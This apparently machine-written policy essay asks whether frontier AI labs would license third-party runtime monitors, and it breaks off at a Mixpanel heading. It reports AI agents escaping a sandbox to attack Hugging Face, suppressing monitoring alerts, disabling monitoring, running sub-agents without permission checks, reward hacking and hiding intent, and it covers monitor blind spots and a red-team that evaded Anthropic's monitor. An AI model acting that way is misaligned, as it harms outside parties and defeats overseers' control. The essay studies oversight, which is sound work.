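# Whether frontier AI labs would adopt third-party runtime monitoring, and what governs the choice

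## What runtime monitoring is and who can supply it

Runtime monitoring means watching an AI model while it trains or works, to catch harmful or unauthorised behaviour. The software, called a runtime monitor, flags or blocks whatever looks harmful. Unlike testing before release, which uses prepared tasks, monitoring covers whatever the model is doing at the time. Several frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, use monitors on their own systems, but few describe them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, names only two labs that have published information about their monitoring of internal agents: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

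Most current concern is about agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or a browser and work through many steps without a person approving each one. Labs use agents for much of their own work, often with models they have not yet released. A lab's use of its own models for its own purposes is called internal deployment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that internal agents may work under fewer restrictions than public versions and may be able to reach the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), production code and the controls that start a training run. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but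 it was not running them on that test.

Here, a vendor is an outside company that supplies monitoring software for a lab or its customers to run. Whether a lab would use a vendor depends a good deal on what the software needs access to and what it can do.

### One action, from log to response

Suppose an engineer at a lab asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent searches the code, finds a password for an unrelated database, and issues a command to log in with it. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides monitoring into logging, analysis and enforcement, which apply to the command in that order.

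The program that connects the model to its tools keeps a log, or transcript, of the engineer's request, the command, its output, and the chain of thought, which is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Transcripts can be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because environments had reset or runs had ended early. Charnock and colleagues report that in roughly 7% of the transcripts the nonprofits reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from the real ones. A monitor that reads only the transcript would miss this, which is a reason to check the transcript against network logs and other records that the agent does not write.

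The next step is analysis. Reading all activity with a strong model is very costly, so labs often apply a cheap monitor broadly and keep the expensive one for riskier work. The cheap monitor may be a probe, a small classifier that detects a chosen behaviour from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). The expensive one is typically a second language model that reads the transcript, following written instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict or a score. *AI Agent Monitoring*, a page from Apollo Research, a company that tests models and is building its own monitor, describes scoring an agent's whole series of actions for severity from 1 to 10. If the lab had set its threshold at 7 and the login with the stray password scored 8, the monitor would raise a flag.

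Someone then has to find out whether the engineer had permitted the login. In the arrangement GovAI describes, human reviewers examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. They might close the case, cancel the password or shut the agent down. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered internal monitor in which automated investigators examine flagged activity before a human responder does. Some critical alerts can also pause the work automatically, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*.

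### Offline and blocking monitors

Offline monitoring reviews an agent's actions after the agent has carried them out, so the agent may, for instance, have been inside a database for some time before anyone reads a flag raised by the monitor. A blocking monitor holds a command until it has a verdict, and can stop the command from running. Anthropic's auto mode, which allows or blocks the next action of its coding agent Claude Code, works this way. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* treats review after the fact as the minimum labs should do, and predicts that real-time control of the most urgent cases will become necessary as models grow more capable.

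Monitoring that blocks actions is harder to supply than offline monitoring. The monitor must check every action it covers before the action runs, so any delay in the monitor delays the agent, and it must judge each command without seeing what comes after. If the software runs on a vendor's servers and those servers fail, the lab must either halt its agents or let them run unmonitored. An offline monitor that fails for an hour can review the actions it missed from the log.

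Two figures describe how well a monitor of either kind performs. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions or sessions that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. A monitor that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate and be of no use to anyone, so a vendor who quotes one figure without the other has said very little. Harmful sessions are presumably rare, and this makes the false positive rate more important than it looks. If *b* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are genuine is

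*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 80 genuine flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. At ten minutes a flag, review takes about 1,680 hours. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces that to 180 hours, but a lab that does this only by raising the threshold will usually lose some genuine flags too.

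Layering monitors is a way around this. For example, a first stage that uses little compute might catch 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. A stronger second stage might then flag 85% of the harmful sessions it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they would detect about 81% of harmful sessions and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. The first stage's 95% would therefore be a misleading figure to publish. GovAI objects to this sort of reporting because later filters can discard a transcript before any person sees it.

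The detection rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many real attacks went unnoticed. OpenAI and Anthropic estimate it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions and then pass to the monitor. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely these transcripts resemble what a misaligned model would do. A vendor without access to a lab's transcripts is at a disadvantage because it has less to base its attacks on.

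### Where a monitor sits and what it must see

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. Under this approach, OpenAI relies most heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. A monitor can run during training, internal deployment or customer deployment, and it needs different material in each.

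The training runs that matter most here are reinforcement learning runs, the stages in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs or actions. During a run, the lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. A common fault is reward hacking, in which the model collects the reward without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key. Training metrics, such as the average reward, may show a suspicious jump, but a monitor needs transcripts, and preferably the chain of thought, to tell whether the model has learned to solve the problem or to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often state their intention to cheat outright, in phrases like "Let's hack".

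The same research found that when OpenAI penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. For this reason, NDTV Profit reports, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. A faulty connection between monitor and reward could therefore damage the model even without a leak. Labs can also make this kind of mistake when no vendor is involved. Anthropic has reported a configuration error that made the reward depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

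Monitoring internal deployment requires transcripts of the lab's own work. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which access to an agent's chain of thought raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%. A lab that withheld this reasoning from a supplier to protect its secrets might therefore be paying for a much weaker monitor.

In customer deployments, much of the sensitive material belongs to the customer. OpenAI's version for outside users does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. Where supported, it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can direct alerts to their own security teams. A customer can also put a vendor's monitor on the agents it runs, using transcripts it already holds, though these may not include the raw chain of thought. OpenAI warned in 2025 that unrestricted reasoning might be unfit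 to show to users, and suggested having a separate model summarise or clean it.

Of these signals, metrics are the least risky for a lab to show a supplier and activations the most. Metrics are only numbers, but a supplier could infer from them how long a run lasted and how quickly the model improved. Transcripts from internal deployment reveal source code and unpublished experiments, and those from training reveal the tasks and grading methods the model learns from. The chain of thought also shows how the model reaches its answers, and a rival who obtained enough of that text could train another model to imitate it.

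Activations expose the model itself. One way to build a probe shows why. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from a company that sells tools for studying the inside of models, describes finding a signal by difference in means. In its simplest form the method averages the activations over examples with the behaviour, averages them again over examples without it, and subtracts:

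*w* = mean(*a* | cheating) − mean(*a* | not cheating).

The score for a new activation *a* is then the product *w* · *a*, which is high when *a* points in the same direction as *w*. Computing the score takes little compute, but whoever does it must have *a*, and can learn the layer's width by counting the entries in *a*. If a model computed 10,000 numbers at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word), at two bytes a number, a transcript of a million tokens would produce 20 gigabytes of activations from that layer, compared with a few megabytes of text. A probe should therefore run on the lab's machines, alongside the model. Charnock and colleagues single out remote access to activations and other internals as an especially serious security risk, since an attacker who compromised that access might steal weights or insert a hidden fault.

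This order ranks signals by kind, but the amount of data can change it. Complete metrics from a frontier run, including all its settings, would probably be more valuable to a rival than a few isolated transcripts.

Goodfire argues that checking outputs with a second language model is slow and prohibitively expensive at scale, which would make it hard to avoid using activations. Goodfire has an interest in that conclusion, and OpenAI's practice counts against the strong form of the claim. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI skips the probes in its frontier reinforcement learning runs and goes straight to the model that reads transcripts. At least one large lab can evidently afford this, so a vendor might be able to monitor training without using activations.

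### Five ways to obtain a monitor

A lab can build its own monitor, license one from a vendor, buy the vendor, or use open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change. A lab that builds its own can also let outside assessors inspect the monitor. These are independent organisations that examine a lab's models or safeguards and report on them. In an embedded assessment, the assessor works inside the lab for weeks or months with access to internal systems.

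A lab most clearly adopts a third-party tool when it licenses one. Apollo's Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, is a candidate for licensing. Open-source software also counts if people outside the lab maintain it, but using it is weak evidence that the lab trusts them, because the lab can run its own copy without sharing any data with them.

Buying the vendor does not count as adopting third-party monitoring, because the software becomes the lab's own. The purchase may even suggest that the lab wanted the technology without the outsider. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays The Information, reports that an OpenAI executive proposed a price of more than $5 billion for Goodfire and that the companies reached no agreement.

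Inspecting a lab's systems does not count as third-party runtime monitoring either. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, another evaluation group. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things these assessors may see. That is more access than many monitoring vendors would need, but OpenAI still supplies the monitor. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, mentions labs' worry that assessors' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The distinction between inspecting a lab's systems and supplying tools is not always clear, because a single agreement can bring in both an assessor and its tool. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points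 out that Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse OpenAI's models.

Because labels such as "partner" or "evaluator" don't settle cases like that, it is more useful to ask who runs the software, who sees the data, who can act on a flag, and who can end the arrangement. The usual answers are below, though a contract can change them.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Who sees the data | Who can act on a flag | Who can end it |
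|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by the lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Licensed from a vendor | Lab or vendor | Lab; also the vendor if it hosts the software | Lab; also the vendor if it operates a blocking monitor | Either, on the contract's terms |
| Obtained by buying the vendor | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Open-source | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab, which can keep its copy if the project stops |
| Built by the lab, inspected by assessors | Lab | Lab; assessors within agreed limits | Lab; assessors can report | Lab for the monitor; either side for the inspection, unless law or contract binds them |

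The right to end the arrangement matters more once a lab depends on the tool. A lab risks little by trying an offline tool that it can quickly switch off. It risks more if the tool becomes part of a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). If the vendor then withdrew the software, the lab would have to replace it or make the argument again without it.

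## How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both watch their internal agents with monitors they built themselves, so a vendor would have to replace a working system or add to it. The vendor's chances depend partly on how those systems fail. A lab might buy a better monitor if its own misses too much, but a second monitor would not solve the problem of a lab leaving its monitor switched off.

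### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in a March 2026 post, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. The monitor works offline. It reads the full history of a conversation, reportedly within 30 minutes of the end, and notifies a person if it finds something concerning. That person should then dismiss the flag or pause the agent within another 30 minutes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reconstructs this procedure from OpenAI's publications. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which has its own monitor to promote, but its figures are drawn from what the labs have published. On this timetable, an action at the end of a session could go unanswered for about an hour, and one near the start of a long session for much longer.

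Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of monitored internal coding sessions went to human review. A rate this low could come from a good monitor watching well-behaved agents or a poor monitor missing bad behavior, and only a detection rate can show which.

OpenAI's evidence on detection is that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose 100 sessions are harmful and employees report only the 20 most blatant. A monitor that caught those 20 and missed the other 80 would have flagged everything the employees did, but detected only 20% of the harmful sessions.

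OpenAI acknowledges some of the limits of its monitoring. It claims to monitor frontier models in "most" deployment settings, and it lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. In October 2026, it disclosed that some of its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and launched deployments with the monitoring disabled. Those agents could therefore reach the monitor's controls, which is a reason to run the monitor on systems they cannot change, such as a vendor's servers or a separate system built by the lab.

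### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, 2026, and Hugging Face made it public on July 16. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were the likely attackers until four days later, on July 20.

OpenAI was relying on isolation and had not switched on its monitors for the test. The agents escaped the sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This activity would have given monitors a lot of material to check. Even an offline monitor with an hour's delay could probably have raised the alarm on the first day, and a blocking monitor might have stopped the early attempts.

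OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. In September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot that it was not supposed to contact. The misalignment monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Automatic pauses, which OpenAI's system now allows for some critical alerts, would shorten that last delay. A vendor's monitor could do the same only if OpenAI let it stop training runs, which is a lot to ask because interrupting a run is expensive.

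### What Anthropic's monitors cover

Anthropic (2025) listed automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code among the safeguards in its pilot risk report. The fullest account is Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic uses two offline monitors, both Claude models that follow written instructions. The completion-only monitor reads what an agent writes in one turn, including its reasoning. The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads everything the agent could see at that point, such as the employee's request and the earlier steps. With the coding agent that logged in with a stray password, the completion-only monitor would see the command and the reasoning behind it, but not whether the engineer had given permission.

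Reading the whole context takes far more compute, which is presumably why Anthropic does it for a smaller sample. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report from that month, lists the monitoring coverage. "API traffic" here means requests programs send directly to the model.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
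|---|---|---|
| Turns with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Completion only | All |
| Other turns with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

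These shares understate how much of a long session the monitor reads, because the prompt at a late step contains the steps before it. If an agent makes 10 consequential calls and the monitor samples each one independently at 25%, the chance that it reads at least one is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. At 0.2%, though, the chance is only 18% even for an agent that makes 100 calls. The 0.2% row matters most in practice. In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of cybersecurity incidents, and according to the blogger all of those incidents happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

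Further software then removes common false positives and summarises the remaining flags. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week. Pistillo and colleagues compare this with another Anthropic figure, roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, so a person reads about one in 2,000 of those flagged. One or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

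Pistillo and colleagues worry that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 a week. It would take 100 weeks at that rate, but the comparison is a little unfair. Anthropic's filters already dispose of far more than 5,000 raw flags every week, and Pistillo and colleagues concede that staff could read more in an emergency. A surge would instead strain the filters, which select the few cases that researchers see.

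The August report describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from running without permission checks, though its offline monitoring still does not cover every employee on sensitive clusters.

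Evaluations were a larger gap. The April report acknowledged that the pipeline did not cover most evaluations, or reinforcement learning, which has its own monitors. On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a misconfigured test environment at an outside company left them connected to the internet. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar, drawing on the company's own answers, says that the earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. It also says that Anthropic only started going through its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in the answers suggests Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the incidents unprompted. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts,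 after the fact.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted August 31, describes the repairs. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then adapted the classifier for higher-risk reinforcement learning, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it. It also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. The work took about a month, during which Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments.

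### How the labs test their monitors

Anthropic has published more numbers on its monitors than OpenAI has. In April it reported that the completion-only monitor flagged 96% of a set of conversations from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that gives agents a harmful side task to carry out unnoticed. The monitor flagged only 72% of single pieces of reasoning that Anthropic generated by telling a model to play a misaligned character. In some of the cases it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, which Anthropic would still like to catch.

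After Anthropic changed its prompt-and-completion monitor to reason before giving a verdict, the monitor detected 100% of synthetic dangerous transcripts, up from 92%, but it also flagged more ordinary internal traffic, 1% instead of 0.3%. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the false positive rate roughly tripled. However, the two versions ran on traffic from different periods, so the change in the monitor may not explain the whole increase.

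A monitor that scores well on synthetic attacks may still fail against an intelligent opponent. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring pipeline, and the best strategies got past the prompt-and-completion monitor almost every time. METR (2026) judged that current models would find this very hard to repeat, because monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Anthropic likewise argues that its models would be unlikely to exploit weaknesses they don't know about, though it concedes that its defences rely heavily on obscurity. It treats the gaps in coverage as something like a fixed reduction in the detection rate.

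GovAI's objection about later filters concerns Anthropic, whose April report contains only one small test of what happens after a flag. Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the later stages passed on four of them. With only five cases, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic ran no similar test on the filters behind the completion-only monitor, and it regularly updates its filters without measuring how many real cases they discard. The monitors flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs, but neither reached the researchers.

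For a harmful session to end in a response, the monitor must cover it, flag it and pass it on, and a reviewer must recognise it. Writing *c*, *d*, *s* and *r* for the rates at each step, each one measured on the sessions that got through the step before,

overall detection = *c* × *d* × *s* × *r*.

Anthropic measured an 87% flagging rate on long transcripts, and the test with five cases gave an 80% rate for passing flagged cases on. If coverage and reviewer accuracy are 90% each, which are guesses, the chance of detecting a single attempt is about 56%. Anthropic's answer is that a misaligned model would probably act more than once. Two independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one detection to 81%, but the attempts would not be independent if both took place where no monitor was running.

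GovAI recommends that labs publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks them to report the delay between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. Anthropic's table of sampling rates comes closest to what GovAI recommends on coverage. Anthropic has also reported that reviews almost always happen within a week, and within a few days early in a deployment. This is slower than OpenAI's half hour, but slower reviews can still help repair damage and retrain a model.

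Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who check what either lab's monitors flag. They propose planting known flaws among the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers, much as US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Anthropic's experience during training suggests the test would be worth running. Its automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives and left the environments in use.

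GovAI therefore seems right that outsiders cannot assess how effective either lab's monitoring is overall. So neither a vendor claiming to outperform these systems nor a lab rejecting the vendor's product can cite a public figure for how well the systems work.

### The case for building in-house

The most obvious advantage of an in-house monitor is access to the model's reasoning, given how much that access raised catch rates in METR's tests. Anthropic restricts what outsiders can see of this material to stop rivals from training their own models on the transcripts. Since Claude Opus 4, it has by default shown users a summary of the model's thinking, and with Claude Fable 5 it began having a small model paraphrase much of the text an agent writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on production transcripts, and found that they clearly reduced the models'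 gains in coding and cyber-offence. A vendor that needed raw reasoning from internal agents would need an exception to this policy for the models Anthropic most wants to protect.

Running the vendor's software on the lab's own machines would avoid exporting the text, but the vendor's engineers would still need realistic examples to tune the monitor and would need to know its weaknesses. Anthropic removed the details of its monitors' weak points from its public reports to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. It did share such details, under close conditions, with the METR researcher who spent three weeks inside the company. The exercise revealed several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. Sharing these details with a standing supplier would be harder, because more people would know them and the supplier might have several competing labs as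 customers.

Monitors also change quickly. Between April and August, Anthropic moved its prompt-and-completion monitor from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and after the July incidents it built and deployed a blocking classifier within weeks. During training, a finding can lead to changes well beyond the monitor. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and that it was gaming a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments. A vendor could have noticed the pattern, but only Anthropic could restart the run and change the environments, and it would want a detailed enough explanation to justify losing three days of an expensive run. Speed also has drawbacks, as the untested updates to Anthropic's filters show. A vendor required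 to validate each release might be slower but more reliable.

The lab also gets research data from its monitor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model, but that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the cyber incidents. Because pre-release tests miss so much, the sessions flagged by the monitor are among the best evidence a lab has about its own model, and the lab uses them to revise training. A lab therefore wants to own this data, but it could still license the software that selects it.

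Scale affects the choice mainly through price. At 50 million transcripts a week and, say, 20,000 tokens each, reading everything once would take a trillion tokens a week. A lab that runs its own models would use its own computing capacity for this. A vendor whose monitor depends on another company's model would have to buy the tokens, and would probably charge the lab more than the lab would spend doing the work itself. This argument would be weaker if the vendor used a cheap probe or a small specialised model, or if its software could call the lab's own model.

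### The case against

Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor the work of other Claude models. To check whether the models cover for one another, the company had researchers spend tens of hours reading transcripts and ran small tests of whether a model acting as monitor would overlook another copy's bad behaviour. It found nothing worrying, but concedes that the test scenarios were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model did much of the grading.

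Two models with similar training can make the same honest mistake, and this may be a greater danger than deliberate cover-ups. In one of the cyber incidents, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A monitor with the same habits of reasoning might well have accepted that argument. A monitor built on a different company's model would be less likely to share the flaw, which is perhaps the best technical reason to use an outside vendor. This reason applies only if the vendor uses a different model. If a vendor built its product on Claude and sold it to Anthropic, the product would have new instructions and a new interface but much the same blind spots.

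A lab that runs its own monitor also judges whether the monitor is working, and may not notice when it stops. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure in a related safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers. The setting that switched them off also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing looked wrong. When Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse. An outside supplier might have noticed the failure, if only because a customer's traffic had fallen to zero.

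The public knows about that failure because Anthropic chose to report it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi took the August disclosures as moderately good news, presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. Outsiders can hardly check that presumption, and a vendor would not help much, because the lab would be its customer and could bind it to confidentiality. Outside assessors are meant to provide the independence that a vendor would lack.

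In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded from public materials that companies' internal use of AI was largely unmonitored, although AI was already writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests. He argued that a carmaker can drive a prototype around its own campus without endangering outsiders, but an AI system might help write the code that is supposed to contain it. The Hugging Face break-in, in which an internal test harmed another company, supported his general point. OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor most internal agent use, but their worst failures of 2026 happened where monitoring was absent or very thin. Adler's advice to assume that labs lack full visibility still seems sensible for those that have published nothing about their monitoring.

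Gaps like these weaken the case for in-house monitoring but do little to strengthen the case for vendors. No monitor was reading the relevant activity during either the attack on Hugging Face or the job deletions on Anthropic's cluster. A licensed monitor would have missed both too, because it can read only what the lab sends it. To find such gaps, a vendor would need the lab to share its records of where its models are running, so that it could compare them with the sessions it receives. Anthropic is addressing the problem more directly, with controls meant to stop employees from accidentally running agents under weaker safeguards. Those controls act on every internal request to its models, which is probably one of the last places a lab would accept an outsider's software.

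## Four earlier suppliers: Neptune, Promptfoo, Mixpanel and Irregular

Labs have already let outside suppliers into some sensitive parts of their work. For more than a year, OpenAI tracked its training runs with software from Neptune, a start-up in Warsaw. Promptfoo made tools for testing AI applications, Mixpanel supplied web analytics, and Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for several labs. A runtime monitoring vendor would face many of the same questions about access, security and ownership, although none of these four sold OpenAI a runtime monitor. OpenAI bought Neptune and Promptfoo, dropped Mixpanel after a data breach, and kept working with Irregular after one of Irregular's tests let OpenAI's models onto the internet.

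### Neptune

Neptune made an experiment tracker, software that records and plots the progress of a training run. During the run, the training program sends it numbers such as the loss (a measure of the model's error) and the gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect that error). Neptune advertised that it could record tens of thousands of these metrics, layer by layer, and its demonstration project had more than 50,000 for each run. Some of the metrics concerned activations, but these charts normally show a summary, such as the activations' average size, and a probe would need the activations themselves.

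Layer-by-layer detail matters because an average can hide a fault in one layer. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the gradient in one of them grows to ten times its normal size. The average over all the layers rises by only 9%, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise, though the fault might ruin the run. An engineer who sees the spike in that layer can stop the run, return to an earlier step and branch off with different settings. Neptune kept the history of both branches on the same chart. A tracker like this is useful for monitoring the health of the training process, but of little use for monitoring the model's behaviour.

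Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used the software to compare different versions of its models. According to OpenAI (2025), the two companies had also worked together on tools for comparing thousands of runs and analysing metrics across layers. OpenAI must therefore have told an outside company a fair amount about how its researchers work. Neptune offered both a hosted service and a version that customers could run on their own machines. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which it used, so it's unclear how much of its data Neptune's staff could see. Even so, this is the best precedent for a lab licensing outside software to monitor its training.

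OpenAI, which had been licensing Neptune's tools, announced on December 3, 2025 that it had agreed to buy the company. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he planned to integrate the tools "deep into our training stack". OpenAI paid in stock and did not disclose the terms. The Information reported that the price was below $400 million, according to Bloomberg. Verdict puts Neptune's total funding at a little over $18 million, so its investors could have done well even at a price far below $400 million.

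Neptune's founder announced in *We are joining OpenAI* (Niedźwiedź, 2025) that the company would wind down its external services within a few months, so its other customers had to leave. Neptune stopped accepting new customers at once and gave users of the hosted service until March 5, 2026 to export their data (Neptune, 2025). It refunded the unused part of their subscriptions, published guides for moving to competing trackers, and promised not to transfer customers' content to OpenAI. After the deadline, it deleted any data they had left.

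Customers who ran Neptune on their own machines fared better. According to Neptune's *FAQ* on the shutdown, their copies would keep working while the licence key remained valid. However, Neptune withdrew the installation files on March 8 and ended its support, so these customers could not expect anyone to fix the software.

Neptune's users included Samsung, HP and Roche, which do not compete with OpenAI in building frontier models. They also included Poolside, which trains its own language models. One of Poolside's engineers had praised Neptune on the company's website, explaining that a gap in the loss curve would be a serious problem during training. After OpenAI bought Neptune, a developer in Poolside's position had about three months to replace a tool it used on its most important work. OpenAI's wish to build the tools into its own systems is enough to explain the purchase, but competitors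 lost the tool whether or not OpenAI intended to deprive them of it.

### Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. Its software sends prompts to an AI application and checks the answers against criteria the developer wrote. It can also simulate attacks. Before launching a customer-service chatbot, for example, a shop could test whether a customer can trick it into revealing someone else's orders. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. The company had 23 employees.

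On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies to create and run AI agents. OpenAI did not disclose the price, and reports of Promptfoo's earlier valuation differ. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives $86 million after a funding round in July 2025, while Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million. Both cite the data company PitchBook.

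Promptfoo's code is still available under the open-source MIT licence after the sale, though its project page now describes it as part of OpenAI. Webster and D'Angelo also promised to keep supporting models from other providers. In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down Evals, its own product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo to Evals users. OpenAI was therefore willing to replace a tool it had built with one that began outside the company. But Evals was a product for customers, so we can infer little from this about what OpenAI would do with the monitors on its own agents.

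A rival lab that used Promptfoo could keep its copy, so Promptfoo's sale harmed it much less than Neptune's sale harmed poolside. But OpenAI now employs the project's maintainers, and a rival that distrusted them would later have to maintain its copy itself. This would be harder with a runtime monitor than with most software, because monitors need revising so often.

Switching products also involves more than moving the data. OpenAI warns developers leaving Evals that scores may differ between the two systems, and advises them to validate any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially one that uses a language model as the judge. The same advice applies to a monitor that uses a language model to read transcripts. The lab would have to measure the new monitor's detection and false positive rates from scratch, and either keep the old monitor running in the meantime or accept a gap in monitoring.

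A lab could partly protect itself by contract, requiring a licence that continues if the vendor is sold, a copy of the source code held by a third party, and deletion of the lab's data. Whatever the contract said, the engineers who tuned the lab's monitor would still know which attacks it tends to miss, and after a sale they might be working for a competitor. OpenAI's talks about buying Goodfire suggest that a competitor could buy a monitoring vendor too.

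### Mixpanel

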